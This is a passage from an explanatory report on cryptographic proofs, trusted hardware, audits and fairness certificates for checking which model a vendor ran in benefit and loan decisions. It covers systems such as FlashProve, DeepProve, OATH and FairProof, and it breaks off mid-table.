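One of its standard components is the sum-check protocol. Each entry in a product of the 5,120-wide matrices is a sum of 5,120 terms. The prover treats these terms as values of a polynomial in 13 variables, each set to 0 or 1, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 places, enough for every term. The protocol takes 13 rounds, one for each variable. In each round, the prover sends a short formula in that variable, summed over the 0 and 1 values of the variables still to come. The verifier checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the current total, then replaces the variable with a random number, which gives the total for the next round.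 At the end, the verifier checks one value of the polynomial instead of 5,120 terms. The prover supplies this value with a short proof that it agrees with the commitment to the weights. The probability that a false total passes is at most 2/p per round, or 26/p overall.

The SNARK also has to link the model's layers, since a vendor could otherwise prove that each layer ran correctly but on numbers the vendor chose. Wang's system links them with a chain of hashes. Each layer has its own proof, which contains a commitment to the layer's input and another to its output, and the verifier checks that each layer's output is the next layer's input.

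### Look up the curved steps in a table

Between the matrix products, the model applies functions that finite-field arithmetic cannot calculate directly. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into shares that add up to 1. Normalisation divides by a square root to keep the numbers in a manageable range. The designers therefore calculate each such function in advance for a fixed list of inputs, often 65,536 of them, and publish the results as a table. The prover then shows that every input-output pair the model used appears in the table.

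One common method turns each pair into a single number and compares two sums at a random point. The first sum covers all the model's lookups, and the second covers the rows of the table, each counted as many times as the model used it. If any pair is not in the table, the sums differ at all but a few points.

Tables introduce errors of their own, and the sources disagree about how much these matter. Wang measured almost no loss from tables of 65,536 rows, but the models tested had at most 1.1 billion parameters. Yoon and colleagues also found little loss on small models, but tables of the same size severely degraded several larger ones. At one normalisation step in Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs ranged from 0 to about 65,461, so neighbouring rows were almost one unit apart and 66% of the inputs were assigned to the row for zero. The model's perplexity became about 1,500 times worse. Larger tables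 for that one type of step, with about 16.8 million rows, brought perplexity nearly back to normal.

A proof about the wrecked model would still have been valid, because the model followed its tables exactly. The auditor therefore has to test the integer version, including its tables, because an audit of the original decimal model would not show how well the version in the proof assesses medical evidence.

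### Remove the conversation

The checks so far need a verifier who sends random numbers at the right moments. The vendor can't run such an exchange with every claimant, and a tribunal may want to check the decision years later. In the Fiat–Shamir method, each time the verifier would have picked a random number, the vendor instead hashes everything it has produced so far and uses the result. Changing C changes the hash, and therefore r, so the vendor cannot fit C to an r it already knows.

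But the operator can keep trying different versions of C. Many proof systems use a field of about 2 billion elements because computers can compute in it efficiently. A false product would pass one Freivalds check about once in 2 billion attempts, which a computer can make quickly. Designers therefore repeat the check or draw the random numbers from a larger field. Five independent checks over the smaller field bring the chance that a false product passes below 1 in 2¹²⁸, which is too low for anyone to feasibly succeed through repeated attempts.

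### From small models to 400 billion parameters

Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) presented a system for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) consider both incomplete. They write that zkLLM handles only particular components, such as softmax, and that zkGPT is a partial implementation that covers a single token.

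DeepProve covers every token of an answer without proving each step that generated it. A model generates one token at a time and processes the earlier text again before each new one, so proving every step would take a lot of computation. Once the answer exists, the model can process the prompt and the answer together in one pass and score the possible next tokens at every position. The prover only has to show that the scores from this pass fit the tokens in the answer. Gailly and colleagues proved about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Checking the proofs took between 1 and 3.7 seconds. With the work spread over several machines, they reached 1,855 tokens a minute.

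Some claims about scale rest on projections. The largest complete block Wang measured had a width of 128 and took 94 seconds to prove on one ordinary processor. For GPT-2's width of 768, Wang projects 68 seconds per block on a graphics chip, or about 14 minutes for all 12 blocks in sequence. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that cuts large components into small segments and merges their proofs into one. The paper describes this design as able to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but that claim is not a proving time.

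In 2026, Yoon and colleagues used DeepProve's code but could not prove the whole of a 14-billion-parameter model because it needed too much memory. An earlier system, VerInf, had managed a far larger model, Meta's open 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. It took 14.3 hours to prove a run over 1,000 tokens, according to the Chinese news report *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026). The proof filled 93.6 gigabytes, and checking it took 17.7 hours.

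FlashProve, which Anthropic and researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released in November 2026, proves runs of the same model in minutes. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes. A verifier needs no graphics chip and can check one in 17 seconds with 24 processor threads or 21 seconds with one, according to Pogorelec. Only part of the speedup comes from better methods, because VerInf ran on a small desktop machine and FlashProve on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip from Nvidia. Proof size doesn't depend on the hardware, however, and FlashProve's proofs, unlike VerInf's, are small enough for a tribunal to receive with the other papers.

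| System | Model tested | Reported proving time or speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes for one run |
| DeepProve | GPT-2; Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens a minute |
| NanoZK | One block, 128 wide | 94 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 223 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens |

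### Three choices behind FlashProve's speed

The prover can skip most of Llama 4 Maverick's parameters for each token because the model is a mixture of experts. Many of its layers contain 128 alternative sub-networks, or experts. For each token, a small component called the router picks one of the 128 to run, alongside one expert that always runs. Each token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters, and Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the proving work grows with the smaller number. The proof also has to show that the router picked the right expert, since a vendor could otherwise save money by always running the same one. The proof does not reveal which expert ran.

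The second option is to prove answers afterwards, in batches. The provider sends the answer at once and keeps a full record of the request. Later, separate hardware runs the whole text through the model in one pass and builds the proof. Requests in a batch share some of the work of checking the weights against the commitment. A single request took about 58 seconds, while a batch of 24 took 223 seconds, or a little over 9 seconds each. Larger batches increase throughput only slightly. Razzaq reports 111 tokens a second for a batch of 24 and 123 for a batch of 64, which the project's own guide lists as unreliable on this chip.

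FlashProve also keeps the weights, about 232 gigabytes, in the computer's ordinary memory and moves them to the graphics chip one section at a time. This avoids the memory shortage that stopped Yoon and colleagues, so FlashProve can run on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory.

The provider takes about 39 minutes to prepare the commitment before the first request, and can then use it for roughly 16 million requests. That would cover eight years of claims at the benefits agency, but the agency would probably replace the model sooner, and each new model would need a new commitment.

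### How many words one proof covers

Press accounts, including Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), put FlashProve's speed at about 110 tokens a second. This figure counts every token in the request, most of which the model read rather than wrote. According to 孙's account of the technical report, each proof in the main test checked only the first output token, confirming that the committed model had given it the highest score.

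The researchers also ran a test in which the proof checked every token of the reply. They found no measurable difference in proving time, because a single pass through the model produces the scores for every position anyway. Counting only the reply, the speed was 39.1 tokens a second, or about 360 reply tokens per request at the same 223 seconds per batch. One proof can therefore cover a whole short answer.

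The warehouse worker's appeal could depend on whether the proof covers the whole reply or only one token. Suppose the model writes its assessment first and ends with the word "refuse". A proof of the last token shows that the model would choose "refuse" after the preceding text, but not that the model wrote that text. The agency itself could have inserted the sentence about six hours of seated work, making "refuse" the obvious conclusion. The tribunal should therefore accept only a proof that covers the complete reply, and should check where the prompt ends and the reply begins.

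### What FlashProve cannot yet do for the agency

The most serious limit is the 1,024-token window. The standing instructions, the case file and the reply must all fit into it, and it holds only about 770 English words. Thirty pages of medical reports would take roughly 20,000 tokens. Splitting the file into short pieces would not help, because the model has to weigh the hospital's findings against the family doctor's. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that in August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced a system with a 16,000-token window, which would still be too small for this file. The company labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

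FlashProve also proves a particular version of the model. It takes weights that someone else compressed to 4 bits and converts the calculation to integers. If a vendor answered claimants with the usual decimal version, the integer version might produce a different token at some point in the reply, and the vendor could not then prove an answer it had honestly given. To avoid this, the vendor would have to serve the integer version from the start. That would also benefit claimants, because integer sums come out the same in any order. The result of a decimal calculation can depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers, and this order can change with the number of other requests it is handling.

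The proof assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Commercial chatbots usually pick at random among several likely tokens instead. With greedy decoding, the agency has no random seed to manipulate and gains nothing by rerunning a case with the same prompt, though it could still change the prompt slightly between runs.

Proving takes 70 to 95 times as much graphics-chip time as running the model normally on eight H100s with a standard program. This comparison covers only the stage in which the model reads its input. Writing a reply takes more chip time per token than reading does, so for long replies the ratio to the chip time for the whole answer should be lower. The total chip time is moderate. If every claim fitted into the window, one H100 could prove the agency's 8,000 daily decisions in about 21 hours, so the yearly bill would depend mainly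 on how long the files are.

Because the proof arrives after the answer, a chatbot's user may act on a tampered reply before the check fails. This delay hardly matters for a decision sent to a claimant by post, since the agency could hold each letter until the proof had passed.

Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda", and the benefits agency could not use it today on a realistic case file. Vendors can keep the weights hidden but must disclose the model's architecture, which some may refuse to do. The code is open and comes with machine-checked proofs of the main security properties, so other researchers can examine and improve it.

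### Scorecards and decision trees

Many of the systems that make decisions about people are much simpler than language models. A credit scorecard multiplies each of perhaps 20 facts about an applicant by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether earnings exceed a limit, to reach an outcome. Lenders and fraud investigators often use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees.

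Proving a decision made by trees takes far less work than proving one made by a large language model. A lender that used 500 trees with six questions each would need 3,000 comparisons for one applicant. Llama 4 Maverick needs about 17 billion multiplications for each token, or 17 trillion for a full FlashProve window. A comparison takes more work to prove than a multiplication, because the prover must show that one number is larger than another in a field where numbers wrap round. Even if it took 100 times as much, the trees would need less than a ten-millionth of the work for the full window. In practice, the fixed work of making any proof would offset much of the saving.

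*Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (Zhang, Fang, Zhang and Song, 2020) reports proving a decision tree's accuracy on 5,000 cases in 250 seconds, or a twentieth of a second per case. The tree had 1,029 nodes and up to 23 questions in a row. A proof about a single applicant would take longer than that average, because the fixed work would not be spread over many cases, but proof systems have become much faster since 2020.

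The remaining obstacle for such models is that not everyone can check the proof. *ZKBoost* (2026), a paper written partly at the bank JPMorgan Chase, covers proofs that a lender correctly trained a model with XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees. It lists credit risk and fraud detection among XGBoost's uses. The current version is interactive, so the lender has to exchange messages with each verifier. That may suit a lender and its supervisor, but a rejected applicant needs a proof that can be checked without the lender's cooperation. According to the paper, proofs that the public could check would probably take longer to produce.

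An agency could divide the decision between a language model and a decision tree. The language model would read the medical papers and fill in a short form, with entries such as "hours of seated work: 6", and the decision tree would apply the eligibility rules to the form. The agency could prove the decision tree's step within seconds for every claim, and print the form in the letter. But the warehouse worker disputes the number 6, which came from the language model's step and has no proof. The worker could at least see that number and challenge it with a doctor's report.

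## What do cheaper checks take on trust?

The warehouse worker's case file is about 20 times too long for FlashProve. Checks that need less computation could cover a file of that length, but they require trust that a full proof does not. Depending on the check, the tribunal would have to trust a chip maker, trust an auditor who has a copy of the model, assume that the vendor can't forge a calculation, or assume that two companies aren't conspiring.

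### From the chip maker's key to a signed refusal

Trusted hardware lets the vendor run the model at almost normal speed, and the tribunal gets a chain of signatures instead of a proof. On a server with an Intel processor and Nvidia graphics chips, the chain could look like this:

1. Intel certifies a secret key that only this processor holds.
2. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software it loads.
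3. That software hashes the model's weights and creates a signing key of its own.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the software's hash and the public half of the new key. This is the attestation, and its signature traces back to Intel's certificate.
5. Each graphics chip supplies a similar attestation that traces back to Nvidia, and the processor and the chips encrypt everything they send each other.
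6. For each claim, the software signs the hashes of the case file, the weights and the reply.

The tribunal's clerk checks the signatures and compares the hashes of the software and the weights with those in the auditor's report. Neither the weights nor the case file leaves the machine. But the processor hashes the software only at startup, so if someone later takes over the running program through a bug, the attestation will look the same.

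Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a similar chain for keeping users' data private, in which a key server releases decryption keys only to a machine with the right attestation. The company notes that not all AI chips fully support this protection and says it will rely on its computing providers for physical security in the meantime.

AI systems can run almost as fast with confidential computing as without it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models with and without this protection on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Well-configured systems lost 1 to 3% of their speed when answering requests, while standard software could lose 30 to 40%. Calculations ran as fast as before, and the delay came from encrypted communication. Each instruction to a graphics chip took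 about 12 microseconds longer to send. A test program that sent about 181 separate instructions per step took 2.4 times as long with protection, but only 4% longer when it bundled them into one.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company that may well have an interest in low figures. However, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a study from the university ETH Zurich, found losses of only 4 to 8% on Nvidia's older H100 chips.

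### A circuit board for under $1,000

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat this protection. All three use a small circuit board that the attacker fits between the processor and its memory.

The Battering RAM attack, which works on both Intel and AMD servers, uses a board that cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. WireTap extracts the key that signs attestations in SGX, one of Intel's protection systems, using second-hand parts that cost less than $1,000, as SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the method to current servers, also for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

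Chuang and colleagues took a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine. Anyone with such a key can sign an attestation for software that never ran. The researchers also presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran programs without any protection while passing the checks.

Intel and AMD do not plan to fix this. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no remedy. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a software update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory. In a separate notice, Intel (2025) advises anyone who relies on an attestation to understand how the machine is physically protected. The security specialist Bruce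 Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what such hardware should guard against.

The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who rents computers from a large cloud company and worries about hackers or other customers. It does little for the tribunal, which needs protection against the organisation that runs the machine. If the vendor owns its servers, its staff can open one, fit the board and then sign attestations for the approved model while using a cheaper one to answer the claims. KU Leuven warns that the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace.

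The value of an attestation therefore depends on who has custody of the processor, which a standard attestation does not show. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, gives an example. Google publishes the start-up software for some of its protected machines. The author could run it on a computer in a basement, and the attestation would look the same as one from a Google data centre. Intel has designed an extra signature that lets a data centre confirm it controls a particular processor, but the tools for it were not yet available when the post appeared.

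Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors that are known to be in secure places. For example, a benefits law could require the vendor to run the model in the data centre of a company with no stake in the claims. The tribunal would accept attestations only from processors on that company's signed list, so a dishonest vendor would need an accomplice inside the data centre. Some risk would remain. Tom's Hardware describes a flaw called Fabricked that let a malicious cloud company forge AMD attestations through start-up software that the company controlled.

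### Running the case again

An auditor with a copy of the model can run the warehouse worker's case again and compare the results. This takes no cryptography beyond the commitments in the log, but it reveals more than any other check, because the auditor sees both the weights and the medical file. The auditor also needs computers large enough to run the model, and has to be someone both the vendor and the tribunal trust.

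Two honest runs can still give different answers, because rounding makes the total depend on the order in which decimal numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition of 0.4 rounds back to 100, and the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A graphics chip splits long sums among many processing units, and the split depends on the type of chip and on how many requests it is handling. Usually the difference is too small to matter. But if two possible next words have almost the same score, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

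One solution is for every machine to add in the same order. This is slower, because the software can no longer choose the fastest split for each workload, and the vendor has to accept the slowdown on every claim, not just the audited ones. An integer version of the model, like the one FlashProve proves, avoids the problem, but the vendor would have to use it for every claim too.

The auditor could instead allow for small differences. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*. They ran three-token sequences through small Llama and Qwen models, and added up the differences between the scores that two runs gave to every possible next token. Honest runs of the same model differed by at most 10.9. The smallest difference for an altered model was 471, after a single step of extra training on one example.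 Compressing a model to 8 bits produced a difference of at least 3,499. Pal and colleagues recommend a limit of 15 to 20.

This is a wide margin, but rounding differences may grow over a file of 20,000 tokens. The vendor would also have to record some of the model's internal results with each decision for the auditor to check against. More seriously, a tolerance gives the operator some choice in close cases. If the model scores "grant" and "refuse" almost equally, either answer could be within the limit, and the agency could pick the one it preferred.

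With exact arithmetic, the tribunal would not have to trust the auditor either. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) includes a procedure for two parties who ran the same model and got different results. Both commit to every step of their calculation. A referee compares the two records at the halfway point, continues with the half in which they first diverge, and repeats this until one step is left. The referee then recalculates only that step. Finding one step among a billion takes about 30 rounds. The procedure works as long as either the vendor or the auditor is honest.

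### How many of 2 million decisions?

The auditor can rerun a random sample instead of every claim. Suppose the vendor uses a cheaper model for 0.1% of the agency's 2 million yearly decisions, or 2,000 people. A randomly chosen decision has a 0.999 chance of being genuine, so n random checks all miss the substitution with probability 0.999ⁿ. For a 99% chance of catching at least one, this has to fall to 0.01:

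n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603

The auditor would have to rerun about 18 decisions each working day, or 0.23% of the total. An agency with 20 million decisions would need a sample of almost the same size, because the size depends mainly on the rate of substitution. At a rate of 1%, 459 checks give a 99% chance of catching at least one substituted decision, while a rate of 0.01% requires about 46,000. If only one decision among 2 million were altered, the auditor would have to rerun 1.98 million of them to have the same chance of catching it.

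The sample works only if the vendor cannot predict it. The agency should publish the day's log root first, and the auditor should then choose the cases with a random number from a public source. Rerunning an honest decision must also reliably give the same outcome. A sample of 4,603 would contain four or five substituted decisions on average. If 1% of honest reruns gave a different outcome, the auditor would also have to sort through about 46 false alarms.

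Sampling is a good deterrent against a vendor using a cheaper model to save money. If the vendor saves one cent each time it does this and has a 0.23% chance of being caught, a penalty of more than about $4.35 for each discovered case makes cheating unprofitable on average. Sampling gives the warehouse worker much less protection against an official who tampers with one particular claim, because the auditor has only about a 1 in 434 chance of picking that claim. People affected by these decisions therefore also need a right to have their own cases rerun.

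### Checking one path through the calculation

Anchuri and colleagues' main protocol checks a small part of each calculation, so the verifier does not need a copy of the model. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function. The protocol has four steps:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment to the model's weights in advance.
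2. When it runs the model, it also commits to the trace, the list of every neuron's result, before it knows what the verifier will check.
3. The verifier sends a random number. It selects one neuron in the last layer, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
4. The vendor reveals the weights and incoming numbers for each neuron on this path, with hashes that link them to the two commitments. The verifier recalculates each result.

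For example, if a neuron receives 2 and 3 and its weights are 4 and −1, the sum is 8 − 3 = 5. If the fixed function leaves positive numbers unchanged, the trace should contain 5. Two similar models often differ mainly in their later layers, and a check on a single random neuron would often miss the difference, so the protocol follows a whole path.

For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds. The proof was about 3.4 megabytes and took 12.44 milliseconds to check. On the same computer, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a full proof and 2.36 seconds to check it, although its proofs are smaller, at 183 kilobytes. The trace covered only 64 tokens, but if the time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, committing to the warehouse worker's file would still take about two seconds.

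The protocol is this fast because it offers a weaker guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness. It is meant to catch a vendor that runs a substantially different model and honestly commits to that model's trace. Full soundness would also catch a vendor that invents or edits the trace. The evidence for the weaker guarantee is experimental. The researchers compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 25 texts, and the two models' traces differed measurably. They also tried to forge traces with standard optimisation methods. No forgery came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks, but the researchers acknowledge that better attacks may exist.

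The vendor could forge a decision more simply by changing one neuron's result in the middle of the calculation, by enough to turn "grant" into "refuse", and calculating everything after it correctly. The protocol would usually miss this, because only that neuron is inconsistent with its inputs, and in a layer of N neurons a random path passes through it with probability 1/N. Anchuri and colleagues accept that no protocol that checks a single path can guarantee a higher chance of detection. They also write that the guarantee extends to full soundness for models with only two possible answers, because a forger can only flip the answer. This is hard to reconcile with the 1/N limit, since changing one neuron may be enough to flip it.

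Llama-2-7B has layers of 4,096 neurons. If the vendor tampered with 2,000 claims in this way and the tribunal checked one path for every claim, it would have about a 39% chance of catching at least one forgery. To catch a particular forgery with 99% probability, the tribunal would have to check about 18,900 paths. At 3.4 megabytes each, these would take up 64 gigabytes. The model's weights take up only about 14, so sending the tribunal the whole model would be easier.

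The protocol is also not zero-knowledge, because every check reveals some of the weights, along with intermediate results that depend on the claimant's file. It is best suited to catching a vendor that routinely uses a cheaper model and would not bother to forge traces, and is a poor safeguard against anyone determined to change one person's result.

### Hiding test questions in a private request

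Some systems let a vendor run a model on a prompt it cannot read. Pal and colleagues use this secrecy to check the vendor's work. In their first method, the agency adds three test tokens at random places in the prompt and configures the model so that they do not affect the rest of the text. The vendor returns scores for every position without knowing which positions are tests. The agency then compares the scores at the test positions with a list of correct answers that a trusted party calculated beforehand.

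A vendor that wanted to run the right model on the test tokens alone would have to guess where they were. With a prompt of 100 tokens, the chance of guessing all three positions is 1 in 176,851. But the vendor could skip part of the prompt and hope it contained no test tokens. A vendor that dropped one page of a 30-page file would pass about 90% of the time.

The second method therefore also adds one of 100 secret patterns of small changes to all the ordinary tokens. The agency uses a small program to recognise the pattern in the results, and a vendor that skipped a token would have at most a 1 in 100 chance of guessing the pattern. The program is right about 99% of the time, but it has to be right at every position. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly reject an honest answer to a 128-token prompt about 72% of the time. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the method can both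 reject honest answers and accept dishonest ones.

In tests with SIGMA, which uses multi-party computation to split the work between two parties, a one-token reply from Llama-2-7B took 22 seconds, compared with 370 seconds for zkLLM on the same hardware. A 100-token reply took about 38 minutes instead of 10 hours. Most of the time with SIGMA is spent keeping the prompt private, and the checks add little.

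FlashProve has since removed much of this advantage because it needs only about a minute for a far larger model, though on a newer chip. Pal and colleagues' method is now attractive mainly to an agency that already uses private inference. If the two parties collude, they can read the prompt and find the test tokens. Trusted hardware could hide the prompt with much less overhead, but an owner who can read the hardware's memory could also find the test tokens.

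In an appeal, the method also protects the agency rather than the claimant. The agency knows where the test tokens are, so it can check that the vendor ran the right model, but a tribunal would have to trust the agency's account. The claimant would have independent evidence only if someone other than the agency sent the request and kept the test positions secret.

### Choosing a check for the disability claim

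Until full proofs can cover long case files, combining trusted hardware with reruns is the most practical choice for the warehouse worker's claim. The vendor would run every claim on trusted hardware in an independent data centre, and an auditor would rerun all disputed claims and a random sample of the rest. If the vendor forged an attestation, the auditor could still catch it by rerunning the claim, without having to trust the chip makers.

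| Check | Extra computing | What the verifier sees | What the tribunal has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | About 1 to 8% if well configured | Hashes and signatures | The chip makers, the software and everyone with physical access to the machine |
| Rerun by an auditor | One extra run for each claim checked | The model and the case file | The auditor, and a tolerance for rounding unless the arithmetic is exact |
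| Spot check on one path | Milliseconds for a short prompt | Some weights and intermediate results | That the vendor does not forge the trace |
| Hidden tests in private inference | Little beyond the private inference, which is itself slow | Scores at the test positions | Whoever hides the tests, whoever prepared the answers, and that the computing parties do not collude |
| Full proof (FlashProve) | 70 to 95 times the normal chip time for reading the input | The model's architecture, but not its weights | The cryptography and the proof software |

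## Can an operator prove that a secret model is fair or properly trained?

A tribunal that knows which model ran may still ask whether that model treats men and women alike. An auditor with a copy of the model could test this. An operator that wants to keep its model secret can offer a zero-knowledge proof instead. Researchers have built such proofs mainly for small models that score people on a few facts, so a lender is a better example here than the benefits agency.

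### Two definitions of fairness

The first definition, equal approval rates, compares groups. If Ŷ = 1 means approval and S is the applicant's group, the lender meets it when

| Pr(Ŷ = 1 given S = a) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 given S = b) | ≤ θ

where θ is the largest gap the regulator allows. The other definition, individual fairness, concerns one applicant, x. If f is the model, it requires that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

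The distance d measures differences only in ordinary features, such as income, and ignores protected attributes, such as sex. When ε = 0, changing only the applicant's sex must not change the outcome. A larger ε, or radius, extends this rule to people whose ordinary features also differ slightly.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding their yearly income in thousands of euros to twice their number of years in their current job, and approves anyone with at least 50 points. The form also records sex, but the lender doesn't use it in the score.

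| Applicant | Income (€1,000) | Years in job | Score | Score with 6 extra points for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 44 | 6 | 56, approve | 56, approve |
| Ben | 40 | 5 | 50, approve | 50, approve |
| Carl | 38 | 8 | 54, approve | 54, approve |
| David | 36 | 3 | 42, refuse | 42, refuse |
| Ella | 44 | 3 | 50, approve | 56, approve |
| Fay | 40 | 2 | 44, refuse | 50, approve |
| Grace | 34 | 5 | 44, refuse | 50, approve |
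| Hana | 32 | 4 | 40, refuse | 46, refuse |

The original score passes the individual test with ε = 0, because sex has no effect on it. It fails the group test, since the lender approves 75% of the men and 25% of the women. Six extra points for women would bring both rates to 75%, but the score would then fail the individual test. A man with Fay's income and two years in the job would still have 44 points, and the lender would refuse him.

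### A certificate for one applicant

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives each applicant a certificate with the decision. The certificate states a radius within which the model is individually fair to that applicant, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the lender calculated this radius from the committed model.

For Fay, the calculation takes one line. The original score changes from refusal to approval where income plus twice the years equals 50, and her distance from that line is

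(50 − 44) / √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.7

The lender repeats this with her sex changed and reports the smaller of the two distances. It must also show that both versions of Fay get the same outcome, since otherwise no radius would be valid. In practice, it would first rescale the features to make a year comparable with a thousand euros.

The type of neural network that FairProof handles splits the space of possible applicants into regions with flat walls. Within each region it behaves like a simple weighted score, so there is no single dividing line. The search starts in the applicant's region and keeps crossing the nearest remaining wall until it reaches one where the outcome changes. The proof covers the starting region, the distances, the links between neighbouring regions, the final wall and the order of the search. To save work, the system measures the distance to the endless plane that contains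 a wall rather than to the wall itself. This can only make the radius too small, so any error is on the cautious side.

On a German set of loan applications, with foreign workers as the protected group, a certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes to produce and was 43.5 kilobytes. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of at most eight units each and no more than about 130 weights. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be feasible for very large models, because the search may have to cross a huge number of boundaries.

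The radius is also easy to misread, because a larger one doesn't mean that the model treats the applicant more fairly. Hana's radius under the original score is 4.5, larger than Fay's, because her 40 points put her further from approval. Once a score ignores sex, the radius mostly measures how clear-cut the case is. The certificate also treats a postcode as an ordinary feature, even where it reveals an applicant's ethnicity.

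### Approval rates over a million decisions

Equal approval rates are a property of many decisions together. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, prove them in three phases:

1. The lender commits to its model and to a set of test cases. It sets a separate pass mark for each group to bring the approval rates together, and proves that the gap on the test cases is at most θ.
2. When someone applies, the lender and the applicant sign what they send each other. The applicant also sends the auditor a hash of the application and the outcome. This exchange takes about a quarter of a second.
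3. Later, the lender commits to all the applications and outcomes and proves that the gap between the groups is at most θ. The auditor draws a random sample from each group. For each sampled case, the lender proves that the committed model gave that outcome and that the record matches the applicant's hash.

The sample can be small because a lender that wants to shift the gap by δ has to falsify at least δ/2 of the records in one of the groups. If the auditor checks n cases from each group, the lender escapes with a probability of at most

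(1 − δ/2)ⁿ

With 3,800 checks per group, a lender that hides one percentage point of the gap has about a five in a billion chance of escaping detection. If it hides only a quarter of a point, the chance is up to 0.9%. As with an auditor's reruns, the number of checks needed does not grow with the number of decisions.

For logistic regression, a simple weighted score of the kind lenders use, the third phase took about 83 minutes on a laptop. For a network with 130 weights, the first and third phases together took about 6 milliseconds per decision, averaged over a million decisions. Franzese and colleagues estimate that an image network with 42.5 million weights would take 9.7 seconds per decision, or almost four months for a million.

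OATH assumes that the lender cannot invent applicants. If it could, it might add fictitious well-paid women to its records and approve them to raise the women's approval rate, much as the State Department could have entered people who did not exist in the visa lottery. The lender also has to know each applicant's group, which American lenders are often not allowed to ask. A smaller problem is that few applicants would send the auditor a hash, but the auditor could take the hashes from a tamper-evident log instead.

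### Bigger networks and rounding errors

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) combines the model's weights with population statistics, such as the difference between men's and women's average income, to calculate an upper limit on the approval gap without any test cases. A proof for a network with 47 million weights took 343 seconds on a small laptop.

However, the limit is too loose to be useful as a limit. No gap can exceed 1, but the calculated limit for a network with a measured gap of 0.138 was 98.37. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the number as a score for comparing networks of the same design. Even the score is coarse. Two networks with gaps of 0.095 and 0.007 scored 57.0 and 54.8, so a regulator would learn little about a network's gap from a proof that it scored 55.

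*Azkaban* (Baluta et al., September 2026) pointed out a gap in earlier certificates. The methods for calculating them assume exact decimal numbers, but the proofs use rounded ones, and rounding can produce a certificate for a model that does not qualify. Suppose an applicant is 5 points short of approval, and a certificate has to show that small changes cannot make up the difference. Four changes could each add 1.4 points, and the total of 5.6 would flip the outcome. If the proof rounds each 1.4 down to 1, it gets a total of 4 and falsely certifies the decision, even though the cryptography has worked correctly.

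Azkaban calculates with ranges that allow for rounding. In the example, each 1.4 would become 2, the total would be 8, and the lender would get no certificate. Because of this caution, some models that deserve a certificate may not get one. Baluta and colleagues report that their proofs are up to a hundred times faster than those of the best earlier system for individual fairness and cover much larger models.

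A rival system, PANDA, is less strict. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) use it to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer, a property closely related to individual fairness. For networks with 2.9 million weights, a proof took four to six minutes. Zhong and colleagues say PANDA is faster than Azkaban and produces much smaller proofs. But they tested the effect of rounding without proving it harmless. They also ran the timings without the zero-knowledge part, which they expect to increase the times by a small constant factor.

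| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
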